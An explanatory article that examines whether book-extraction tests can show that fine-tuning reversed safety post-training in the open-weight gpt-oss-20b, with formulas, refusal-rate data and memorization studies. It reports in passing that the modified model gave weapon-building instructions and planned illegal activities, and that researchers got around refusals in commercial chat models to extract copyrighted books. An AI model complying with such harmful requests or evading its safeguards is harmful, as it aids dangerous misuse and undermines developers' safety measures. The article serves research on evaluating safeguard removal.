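# Can memorization tests show that safety post-training has been reversed in an open-weight model?

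## What "back to the base state" can mean

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone can then download and change them. Such models usually go through two stages of training. The first teaches the model to continue text of every kind, and the second makes it an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Outsiders sometimes train the published model a little further and announce that they have undone the second stage. One kind of evidence for this claim is that the altered model can again recite passages from its first-stage training text. How strongly this supports the claim depends on which of four meanings "undone" has, and some of them are much stronger claims than others.

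### Tokens, loss and the two stages of training

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence, it computes a probability for each possible next token. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model's output distribution is the full set of these probabilities for every possible preceding text.

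The first stage is pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and its product is a "base model". The training signal is simple. At each position in the training text, the software takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and flips the sign. A probability of 1 gives a penalty of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average penalty is the loss, which Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, define in essentially this form:

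L(θ) = −E[log p(next token | preceding tokens; θ)]

Here θ is the model's weights and E is the average over the pretraining text. Training adjusts θ to lower L. The same average over text that the model did not train on is the held-out loss, a common measure of how well a model predicts text in general. A model can also lower its loss on one passage by memorizing it, which means storing the passage itself in its weights. Researchers usually measure memorization by extraction, which means getting the model to output the stored text.

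A base model given a question may answer it or continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training changes this by turning the base model into a chat model. Developers train it on examples of good replies and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. Safety post-training is the part that teaches a model to refuse or handle harmful requests. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, learned at this stage to refuse a wide range of requests, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

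Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on other data. Fine-tuning need not change every weight. A low-rank adapter is a small trainable addition to the original weights, which stay fixed. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapter adds a product BA, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only B and A. If d and k are 1,000 and r is 10, the adapter has 20,000 trainable numbers, while W has a million fixed ones. After training, the user can add BA to W and save the sum as an ordinary weight file.

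The product BA has rank at most r, so it can change W in at most r independent directions. If post-training changed W by a matrix of higher rank, no adapter of rank r can subtract that change exactly.

### Four claims and how they relate

Call the chat model after such further fine-tuning the modified model. Someone who says that it is back at the base state may mean any of these:

1. Weights: the modified model has the same weights as the base model.
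2. Distribution: it gives the same next-token probabilities as the base model after any preceding text.
3. Memorization: pretraining text that the base model could output, and the chat model could not, is accessible again.
4. Refusals: it no longer refuses harmful requests.

The claim about weights implies the others. Equal weights, run with the same software at the same numerical precision, produce equal probabilities. Extraction and refusal tests depend only on a model's output, so equal probabilities give equal results on both, apart from random variation from sampling. Memorization therefore returns only to the base model's level, and a model with restored weights still cannot produce a passage that the base model could not.

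Returning a model to its base state would not remove all refusals, because base models also refuse. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) measured refusal rates of 21% for the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 98% for the chat version. Both teams used the crude method of counting replies with stock phrases such as "I can't" at the start, and a base model's behavior can shift with small changes to the prompt. Still, a faithful restoration of the Llama base model would decline about one harmful request in five under the same test, so a modified model that declined none would differ from the base model in refusal, the behavior that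 people most often cite.

None of these implications runs backward. Start with the step from distribution to weights. Inside a neural network, each layer has many interchangeable units. Swap two of them, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, and every sum in the next layer has the same terms in a different order. The weight file has changed and the output has not. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, found a continuous version of this in the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. An attention layer multiplies a matrix of "queries" Q by the transpose of a matrix of "keys" K. For any rotation matrix R, the product R·Rᵀ is the identity, so

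(QR)(KR)ᵀ = Q·R·Rᵀ·Kᵀ = Q·Kᵀ

and one can rotate both sets of weights by any amount without changing a single output. (Many newer models insert a position-dependent rotation between queries and keys, which rules out most choices of R there. A similar trick with the layer's "value" and "output" matrices still works.) *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists further changes of this kind, among them the exchange of complete attention heads, and makes no claim that its list is complete. It also covers low-rank adapters: their effect depends only on the product BA, so two adapter files can hold different numbers and still yield the same merged model.

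Fine-tuning that starts from the chat model is unlikely to produce a shuffled or rotated copy of the base model. But because such copies have the same outputs as the base model, even a perfect match of output distributions would not establish that the weights match. Recovering the weights is a separate research problem. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) defines it as finding the pretrained weights to within a precision ε, given several models made from the same source by low-rank fine-tuning. A single chat model does not provide such a collection. Jack Morris, who released a modified gpt-oss model as gpt-oss-20b-base, accordingly claims to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error" and not its weights, as VentureBeat (2025) reported.

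Memorization also does not show that a model has returned to the base model's output distribution. One could train a chat model on a single novel until it recites the novel, while barely changing how it responds to other inputs. A less artificial example is gpt-oss-20b-base, which reproduced three of six book excerpts in Morris's short tests but still sometimes behaves like a polite chatbot when the prompt is formatted as a dialogue. This is weaker evidence than the novel example, because a true base model may also play the assistant when given a dialogue to continue.

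A model can have a low refusal rate even if no one has reversed its safety training. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official chat model from the French company Mistral, complied with about 70% of the requests on a harmful-request benchmark in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). Lowering a model's refusal rate also does not necessarily make it recite memorized text again. For example, a model trained to answer every prompt with the word "yes" would never refuse, but it would not recite memorized text either.

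A model can also recite a novel and still refuse to explain how to build a weapon. Du and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that post-training can change refusals while leaving stored knowledge largely in place. They traced where Llama-3.1-8B stores simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and compared the maps for the base and chat versions. The correlation was at least 0.98 on all seven of their datasets, although the refusal rate had risen from 21% to 98%. Recalling simple facts is only loosely comparable to reciting verbatim passages, but the result gives a reason to doubt that stored pretraining content is good evidence about safety post-training, since that content may have been present both before and after it.

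### "Inverse alignment" and the choice of metric

Ji and colleagues give the idea of a return to the base state a formal definition. Start with a language model p₀. Align it on a dataset Dₐ to get an aligned model p₁. Then perform some operation on p₁ with a second dataset D_b that is much smaller than Dₐ, and call the result p₀′. The step from p₁ to p₀′ is inverse alignment if

ρ(p₀′, p₀) ≤ ε

where ρ is a given measure of how far apart two models are in behavior or distribution, and ε is the tolerance. The condition on size excludes the trivial route of training the model all over again. Outsiders often cannot check it, because companies seldom publish how much post-training data they used.

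What the definition requires depends mostly on the choice of ρ and ε. If ρ is the largest difference in next-token probabilities over all possible texts and ε is zero, the definition becomes the distribution claim. If ρ is the difference in refusal rates, a model can meet the definition while resembling the base model in no other way. Ji and colleagues use the compression rate, which measures how compactly a model could encode a dataset and amounts to the loss on that dataset. Two models can have the same average loss on a collection of text even if one predicts the prose better and the other predicts the code better. Equal compression is therefore a weaker finding than equal distributions. Their experiments track training losses and scores for the tone and safety of replies, so they do not measure closeness to the base model token by token.

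The choice of test text matters as much as the formula. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compares the base model Olmo-3-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Both models were given the same preceding text, taken from the trained version's answers to math problems, and the KL divergence between their next-token distributions was computed at each position. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are equal. It peaked within the first two tokens of the answer and stayed small afterward. Yet on MATH-500, a set of math problems, the base model got 42% right and the trained version 75%. An average over answers thousands of tokens long therefore makes the two models look nearly the same, even though they differ greatly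 in their first two tokens and in their accuracy. This pair differs in reasoning training, not safety training, so the numbers do not carry over to refusals, but averages can hide differences there in the same way.

The tolerance ε has to be judged against the distance between the chat model and the base model. If the chat model already lies within ε of the base model under the chosen ρ, as could easily happen when ρ is an average over ordinary web text, then it passes the test before anyone has modified it. In that case, a pass by the modified model doesn't show that safety post-training has been reversed.

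### The three-way comparison

For this reason a sound test measures three models, the base, the chat and the modified one, on the same material and under the same conditions. Write B, C and M for their scores. The recovered share is

R = (M − C) / (B − C)

The value is 0 if fine-tuning left the score at the chat model's level and 1 if it returned the score to the base model's level. A negative value means the score moved away from the base model's level, and a value above 1 means it went past that level.

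In an invented example, testers try to extract the same 100 pretraining passages from three models and get 40 from the base model, 10 from the chat model and 25 from the modified model. The chat model's count is 30 below the base model's, and the modified model regains 15 of those 30, so the recovered share is (25 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 0.5.

The formula works for any score, including refusal rates. With the figures Du and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B, a modified model that never refused would have a recovered share of (0 − 0.98) / (0.21 − 0.98), or about 1.27, meaning it had overshot the base state. If the score is a distance from the base model, such as a KL divergence, B is zero and the formula reduces to 1 − M/C. Du and colleagues use a similar measure to judge how strongly an intervention changes a model's answers, dividing the change it produced by the largest possible change.

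A recovered share of 1 means only that the modified model matches the base model on one score. In the invented example, the modified model could reach 40 passages, but not the same 40 as the base model, so testers should also compare the results item by item. The share also depends on the scale. Loss and perplexity (the exponential of the loss) always rank the three models in the same order, but they generally give different shares. If the base and chat models score almost alike on a test, the denominator is close to zero and sampling noise can produce almost any value.

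### When the base model was never released

All of this requires access to the base model. The developers of Olmo-3-7B published its training data, intermediate checkpoints and recipe, which made the comparison by Wang and colleagues possible. OpenAI published gpt-oss only in its post-trained form. Without B, a tester cannot calculate the recovered share or the distance from the base model. The tester can still compare M with C, which can show that fine-tuning changed the model but not how far it moved back toward B. In the invented example, a tester without the base model would see extraction rise from 10 passages to 25 but could not tell whether 25 was halfway back to the base model's count, equal to it, or above it.

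A base model from another family is a poor stand-in for a modified model's own base. Refusal rates vary widely among base models. The three models in the post by Kissane and colleagues averaged 48%, while a comment under the post gives 13% for Pythia 12B. Part of the reason may be that many developers no longer pretrain only on general text. Qwen2's developers mixed instruction data into pretraining, according to the technical report quoted in other comments there. Wang and colleagues found that the late pretraining data of Olmo-3-7B contains synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which begin with "Okay". So if a modified model reasons step by step or answers like an assistant, that behavior may be left over from post-training or may already have been present in its base model.

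Two further unknowns apply to gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, so a modified gpt-oss model that answers such questions badly may match its base. OpenAI also carried out post-training with more than 90% of the weights rounded to about four bits each. Many different original values round to the same stored number, so a tester cannot recover the original values from the published file alone. A tester would need the pretrained checkpoint from OpenAI to compute a recovered share for gpt-oss.

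## The gpt-oss-20b-base claim and the evidence offered for it

In August 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Jack Morris released a modified version of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, called gpt-oss-20b-base. Morris was then a PhD student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta. He had fine-tuned the model on ordinary web pages, and he wrote on X that this had "basically reversed the alignment part of LLM training". He said the model had stopped reasoning step by step and gone back to predicting the next token of generic text.

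According to VentureBeat, Morris first tried clever prompts, which did not work. A conversation with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, then led him to the idea that if most of what the model learned in pretraining is still in its weights, a small change to them might be enough to bring the old behavior back. Morris trained a low-rank adapter with about 60 million parameters, 0.3% of the model's 21 billion, and merged it into the model. Merging changes nearly every entry of each matrix the adapter applies to, so more than 0.3% of the stored weights can differ from OpenAI's.

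### What Morris claimed

Morris described the result on X as a reversal, but after questions and criticism there, he settled on the narrower claim that he had recovered the base model's distribution "with some error". On the model's Hugging Face page, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, he describes it as a version of gpt-oss-20b that he fine-tuned "to function as a base model" and warns that it is a research prototype. The page includes no measurement of loss or distance that would quantify the error.

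Even the narrower claim does not follow from the way Morris trained the model. Fine-tuning on web pages lowers the model's average loss on those pages. If D is the distribution of text in the pages and q is the model's distribution, the expected loss is

loss = H(D) + KL(D ‖ q)

H(D) is the entropy of the pages, or how unpredictable their text is, and it doesn't depend on the model. The second term is the KL divergence between D and q, and lowering it brings the model's predictions closer to the distribution of text in the web pages. No term in the formula measures how close the model is to OpenAI's base model, which was trained on a different collection of text.

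The two targets would be close together if OpenAI had pretrained mostly on similar pages. But VentureBeat reported that some critics of gpt-oss argued the models appear to have trained heavily on synthetic data, which is text written by other AI models. If they are right, the true base model probably produces more text of that kind than Morris's version does.

Morris answers that such a small adapter, trained on familiar kinds of text, teaches the model nothing new and only re-enables what it could already do. This is persuasive about knowledge, since an adapter of this size could hardly have taught the model English or the contents of many books in a short training run. It is less persuasive about the distribution of the model's output, because a small adapter can easily change how often a model writes like a forum post or a textbook. The true proportions in the base model are unknown.

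### The text samples and the lost refusals

The first piece of evidence is that the model writes natural-looking text. Morris posted nine samples on the model's page. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", the model added eight more quiz questions instead of naming Paris, as a chatbot would. It continued "Hello!" as a reader's comment on an article about the cannabis industry in Florida, where a chatbot would have greeted the user. It continued "google.com/" as a long web address full of advertising codes.

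These samples are good evidence that the model no longer treats every input as a message to an assistant, but much weaker evidence that it matches the base model. Morris chose the prompts, showed one output for each and printed nothing from the original model for comparison. A chat model that had just been trained on web pages would tend to produce similar text even if it were still far from its own base model.

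The second piece of evidence is VentureBeat's report that the modified model gave instructions for building a weapon, listed profanity and planned illegal activities, all of which the original would refuse to do. The report doesn't give the number of requests or refusals for either model. Real base models decline some harmful requests, and OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data, so examples of compliance cannot show how the unreleased base model would have behaved.

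### The assistant that remains

Morris also reported signs that the post-training had not been fully reversed. The model sometimes responds like a polite chatbot in labeled dialogues. It can also still carry out reasoning tasks when the user formats the input with the original chat template, the special markers that gpt-oss expects around each message. Morris expected its performance with the template to be "somewhat degraded across the board", but gave no scores.

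Critics based an objection on this in online discussions of the release. They argued that post-training teaches a model an assistant character and also trains it to treat every text as a conversation with that character. In their view, Morris's fine-tuning stopped the model from treating every text as a conversation but left the character in place, so any input that resembles a chat brings back the old replies.

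A simple formula makes the objection more precise. Suppose the model's prediction is a blend of two others:

p(next token) = s · p_chat + (1 − s) · p_doc

Here p_chat is what the model would predict if the text were certainly a chat, p_doc is what it would predict for an ordinary document, and s is the weight it gives to p_chat. A real network may not work this simply. In this simplified account, post-training creates p_chat and pushes s toward 1 for every text. Fine-tuning on web pages then lowers s for texts that look like web pages but leaves p_chat unchanged.

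The effect could be large. Suppose the model has memorized the opening of a novel, and the correct next word has a probability of 0.6 under the document reading and 0.01 under the chat reading. With s at 0.99, the blended probability is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.6, or about 0.016. With s at 0.05, it is about 0.57. The model would go from almost never producing the correct word to producing it more than half the time, with no change in its memory of the novel or its assistant character.

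The formula is consistent with complaints from some early users of the original gpt-oss, who said it produced gibberish or chatbot prose when they gave it document-like text without the chat markers. A value of s near 1 would cause this. The formula also implies that the modified model should be close to its base on novels and news articles, and close to the chat model on text that resembles a conversation. Comparing the models on both kinds of text could test this, if the base model were available.

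The model's behavior with the chat template is stronger evidence of remaining post-training than its polite replies in labeled dialogues, which a true base model might also give. Developers normally introduce a template's special markers in post-training. If OpenAI did so too, its base model never learned what the markers mean, and a model that reasons properly inside them is drawing on its post-training. In that case, its output distribution for those inputs has not returned to the base model's.

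This does not refute Morris's claim if the claim covers only ordinary documents. But equality of distributions requires the claim to hold for any preceding text, and it fails on the chat template unless "some error" is read broadly enough to include a working chat model. One commenter went further and dismissed the release as a misnamed fine-tune. That objection is weaker, because a fine-tune could in principle reproduce the base model's distribution, and only a measurement can show whether this one does.

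Later public test results do little to show whether safety post-training was reversed. The *gpt-oss-20b-base* page on CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists results from a Polish-language leaderboard. The model scored 85.6% on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, and averaged 48.9% across the whole leaderboard, ranking 138th. These scores measure how well the model handles Polish, which a chat model and its base can both do well or badly.

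### Three of six book excerpts

Only the third piece of evidence, the verbatim passages from three of six book excerpts, concerns memorization. From it, VentureBeat draws the modest conclusion that some memorized material is "still accessible".

Six excerpts are too few to estimate the success rate for books in general precisely. With three successes in six trials, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. The calculation also assumes that the six were drawn at random from the books of interest. Models memorize famous books far more thoroughly than obscure ones, so a sample of classics will give a higher rate than a random sample from a library. VentureBeat does not name the titles.

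Whether the three successes show memorization depends on the length of the matches, not the sample size. A model does not reproduce a long passage word for word by luck, so long matches would mean that those three passages are in its weights. Matches of only a few words may be common phrases or good guesses. The article does not give the lengths, and the question of how long a match must be arises in any extraction test.

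Morris's text samples include the closest thing to a published example. Given the first line of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", the model produced the next 16 words correctly. It then wrote "outgimbling" instead of "outgrabe", the last word of the stanza, and continued with invented nonsense about "a white bope". The model had clearly memorized part of the stanza, which is one of the most quoted in English.

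A larger gap is that neither VentureBeat's article nor the model's page reports how the original chat model, gpt-oss-20b, did on the same six excerpts. The table shows what three successes could mean for the recovered share, where 0 is the chat model's level and 1 is the base model's.

| Chat model | Base model (unreleased) | Modified model | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 |
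| 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 |
| 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | undefined |

All four rows fit the published result. In the last two, fine-tuning recovered no excerpts on balance.

Even the outcome most favorable to Morris would have been weak evidence. If the chat model had failed on all six excerpts, fine-tuning would have gained three and lost none. If gains and losses were equally likely, all three changes would be gains one time in eight, and a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.25. With no losses, getting below the usual threshold of 0.05 takes six gains, so the fine-tuned model would have had to succeed on all six excerpts and the chat model on none.

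The chat model might fail the test even on excerpts it has memorized. It might decline to print copyrighted text when prompted through the chat template, or answer with chatbot prose when prompted without it. The test would count either response as a failure, so a tester should try both formats and report them separately. A clear gain over the chat model also would not show that fine-tuning had restored the base model. *Finetuning Activates Verbatim Recall of Copyrighted Books in Large Language Models* describes chat models that began to recite books by more than 30 other authors after fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, although that fine-tuning was not meant to turn them back into base models.

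### Could the fine-tuning text have contained the passages?

Another possible explanation is that the modified model learned the passages from the web pages Morris used for fine-tuning. People often quote famous books online, so a large collection of web pages will contain many well-known paragraphs. But Morris used only a small sample of such a collection, and a model seldom memorizes a passage after training on it once or twice in a brief fine-tune. This explanation is therefore unlikely for an arbitrary page of a novel, though more plausible for a famous first paragraph.

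If Morris published the excerpts and the list of pages he used for fine-tuning, anyone could check whether the excerpts appear in those pages. The model's page identifies the public collection he sampled from, but not the exact sample. An excerpt missing from the whole collection could not have come from the fine-tuning, but one found there might still have been outside the sample.

The test could also have included a negative control, a case in which a correct result should be impossible. The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word for word* describes one in a study of four commercial models. The researchers tested 13 books and used a novel published in July 2025, after all the models' training had ended, as their control. The first phase of extraction failed on it for every model, which suggests that the successes on other books came from memory. For gpt-oss-20b-base,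 a book first published after the model's release could serve as the control.

### The missing base model

Each of these gaps would be easier to close if OpenAI released the pretrained version of gpt-oss-20b, but there is no sign in its public listings that it has. In August 2026, OpenAI's help page for its open-weight language models covered the two gpt-oss models and two safety classifiers fine-tuned from them. The product and research releases it announced between July and early November 2026 include no base model either. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS*, an outside catalog entry updated in January 2026, links to the same download for the "base" weights as for the weights that users run. It also lists no documentation of the training data, so outsiders cannot look up whether OpenAI trained on the six books.

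Testing the method on Qwen models would solve part of this problem, because Alibaba's Qwen team has published base versions of many of them. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to continue with chat models that do not reason, such as Qwen's. A tester could apply the same kind of fine-tuning to one of these chat models, compare the result with its real base, and calculate the error that Morris mentioned but did not measure. The error for gpt-oss could differ, since its post-training was different and possibly much heavier, but the Qwen result would indicate whether the approach can work at all.

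## Extraction tests and what counts as memorized text

A score of three book excerpts out of six is hard to interpret without knowing what the tester gave the model and how much of its output had to match the book. Researchers who measure memorization have conventions for both, and they have found several ways a test can produce false positives or false negatives.

### The steps of the test

The standard test uses 100 tokens from a passage that is, or probably is, in the model's training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix), without any question or instruction, and compares the next 50 tokens it generates with the real second half (the suffix). In the strict version, every token must match. Looser versions accept a few differences, such as up to five changed tokens. The tester normally uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step instead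 of drawing one at random, so repeating the test gives the same result.

A successful extraction is evidence that the weights contain the suffix, because the suffix was not in the input and the model has no other place to store it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which concerns its outputs. A passage must be in the weights to be extracted, but a model can also memorize a passage that it never outputs.

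A failed extraction is harder to interpret. The passage may never have been in the training data, the model may have trained on it without storing it, or the model may have stored it but not reproduced it from this particular prefix. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give a clear example of the third possibility. With 50-token prefixes from Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*, they could extract about 12.5% of the book from Llama 3.1 70B, a large base model from Meta. With 800-token prefixes, they could extract nearly 80% from the same weights.

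Greedy decoding can also miss text the model has stored. If the model ranks the correct word second at just one of 50 positions, however narrowly, the continuation diverges from the book there and fails the strict test.

### How long a match must be

The usual minimum for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, because shorter matches are often predictable language. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a base model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended, and gave the model 50 tokens of each passage. When the model had to produce only the next 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the unseen ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions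 were therefore what one would expect from good guessing alone. When it had to produce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and about 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

Even a long match is not evidence of memorization if the prompt contains the answer. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked the chat version of the same model to repeat 50-token passages word for word. It did so for 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages it had never trained on, so repeating a passage did not show that the model had memorized it. Leaks in real tests are less obvious. For example, Cooper suspects one in the fine-tuning experiments on Haruki Murakami's novels, where the prompts summarized the passages the model was supposed to recall.

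Famous passages cause a different problem, because a long match on one shows memorization of the passage but not of the book being tested. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues extracted several passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. The passages were quotations from the King James Bible, a speech by Malcolm X and Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, all of which appear on many websites. Copyright notices produce matches for the same reason.

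The "Jabberwocky" sample on the Hugging Face page for gpt-oss-20b-base would fail the strict test, because it has "outgimbling" instead of "outgrabe" after 16 correct words. The match is also less than half as long as the usual standard requires. Even a perfect stanza would have been too short, since only 17 words follow the first line.

A model is very unlikely to produce "borogoves" or "mome raths" by luck, because general knowledge of English doesn't help it predict them. The 50-token minimum guards against easy guesses in ordinary prose, but it is stricter than necessary for invented words. The sample is still weak evidence, because so many web pages quote this stanza that the match can't show whether the model memorized Carroll's book.

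### From yes or no to a probability

A single output also hides how close the model came. It might have given "outgrabe" a probability of 0.4 or of 0.0001, and the page would look the same. Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed a finer measure in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). They calculate the probability that the model produces the exact suffix after the prefix:

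p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ is the probability of the second one given the prefix and the first, and so on. If someone draws n continuations independently, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With open weights, a tester can calculate p without drawing samples by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. The table shows how p depends on the geometric mean of those probabilities, which is the number that gives p when raised to the 50th power.

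| Average probability per token | p for 50 tokens | Chance of a hit in 10 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | over 0.99 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 0.55 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 580 |
| 0.87 | 0.001 | 0.01 | about 3,000 |

A small change in per-token probability greatly changes how often a model recites a 50-token passage. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it recites the passage on most attempts, but at 0.90 it does so only about once in 194 attempts, even though it still predicts every word very well. The two cases differ in loss by less than 0.1 nats per token.

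A change in the probability of a single token can determine whether a passage counts as extracted. Suppose a model gives each of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, and post-training lowers the probability of the first token alone to 0.01, perhaps because the chat model tends to begin with a remark of its own. Then p, the probability of producing the whole passage, drops from 0.61 to 0.006. The model is still as likely as before to recite the other 49 tokens if it is given the first. A little fine-tuning that restored the first token's probability would make the whole passage extractable again. A tester who only counted successful extractions would record the passage as lost and then recovered, even though the model had changed very little.

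### Memorized text that nobody can extract

Probabilistic extraction needs a threshold for p. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues chose a cautious one, counting a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%. To check it, they ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and quotations from older sources, no passage reached the threshold. They also tried longer prefixes on one of the four books, a novel, and the highest p for its own prose was about 10⁻¹⁶, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

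Many memorized passages could fall below such a high threshold. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore used unseen text to set the threshold. They paired each of four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author, which the model could not have trained on. After removing quotations of older material from the newer book, they found the highest probability that the model gave to any 50-token stretch of the remaining text and used it as the threshold for the older book. The four thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

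For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was 10⁻²¹, or an average probability of only 0.38 per token. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel was in passages with a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts. A passage at the threshold would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for the same chance. More than half of the book is therefore in the weights, in the sense that the model predicts it better than any of the unseen prose by the same author, but is too unlikely to appear in practical sampling.

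The exact percentage depends on which newer book is used, since the highest value in one book is not a measured error rate. The gap between the two figures is wide enough that it would probably remain with a different book. A chat model could therefore fail an ordinary extraction test on a book that its weights still largely contain.

### How much open-weight models memorize

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues made the largest set of measurements on books. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated online and was used by several developers for training. They drew half of the 200 at random and chose the rest, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who had sued Meta. They moved a 100-token window through each book 10 characters at a time and calculated p for the second half of each window, the suffix. *The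 Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. For each book they mainly report coverage, the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix with p of 0.1% or more.

Most models had memorized little of most books, but there were large exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had about 96% coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Starting from the book's first few words, the researchers got the model to generate nearly all of it in order. In a separate test on random passages from Books3, the same model passed the threshold on only about 0.6% of them. A model can therefore have a very low average across many books and still have memorized a few of them almost completely.

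The table gives the coverage of six books in five of the models.

| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 88.8% | 12.5% | 73.6% | 26.9% | 8.7% |
| *Ulysses* | 76.1% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | 72.7% | 0.6% | 7.8% | 33.9% | 1.9% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% | 2.9% | 11.9% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
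| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Larger models usually memorize more, but size explains only part of the variation. Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B are close in size, come from the same company and were both trained on Books3, yet Llama 1 65B memorized almost none of *Ulysses* and Llama 3.1 70B memorized three quarters of it. The choice of books matters just as much. A tester who picks *The Great Gatsby* and one who picks *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors suing Meta, would reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

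The threshold also changes the result. For *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, coverage is 96% at a threshold of 0.1%, 91% at 1%, 75% at 10% and 43% at 50%. If post-training lowered every p to a tenth of its value, coverage would fall from 96% to about 91% at the 0.1% threshold, but from 43% to zero at the 50% threshold, because no p could then exceed 10%.

All 14 models in the study were base models, because the standard test suits models that continue text. The study therefore shows how much memorized text a base model can hold, but not how much of that text remains accessible after post-training.

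### Recitation by chat models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial chat models, using a 2025 novel the models had not seen as a control. They had no access to the weights or token probabilities, so they compared long outputs with the books and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first *Harry Potter* book, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their runs on other books in copyright recovered 10% or less. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

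Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the book when simply asked to, while the researchers had to get around refusals in the other two models. The two that complied were chat models with their post-training intact, and they still recited most of the novel. So if a modified open-weight model recites a novel, that is no sign that anyone has reversed its safety post-training.

The low figure for GPT-4.1 is also easy to misread, because the model produced about 3,200 words and then refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues stress that the refusal does not show that the later chapters are missing from its weights. They add that the standard 50-token test is generally ineffective on chat models, which tend to reply to a text instead of continuing it.

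### Controls for a base-state claim

The comparison with the original chat model needs the same passages, prefixes and scoring rule. For open-weight models, the tester should compare the values of p as well as the generated text. The calculation uses the book's own words as input, so a refusal cannot cut it short. The chat model's usual response patterns can still lower p, so testing both with and without the chat template remains important.

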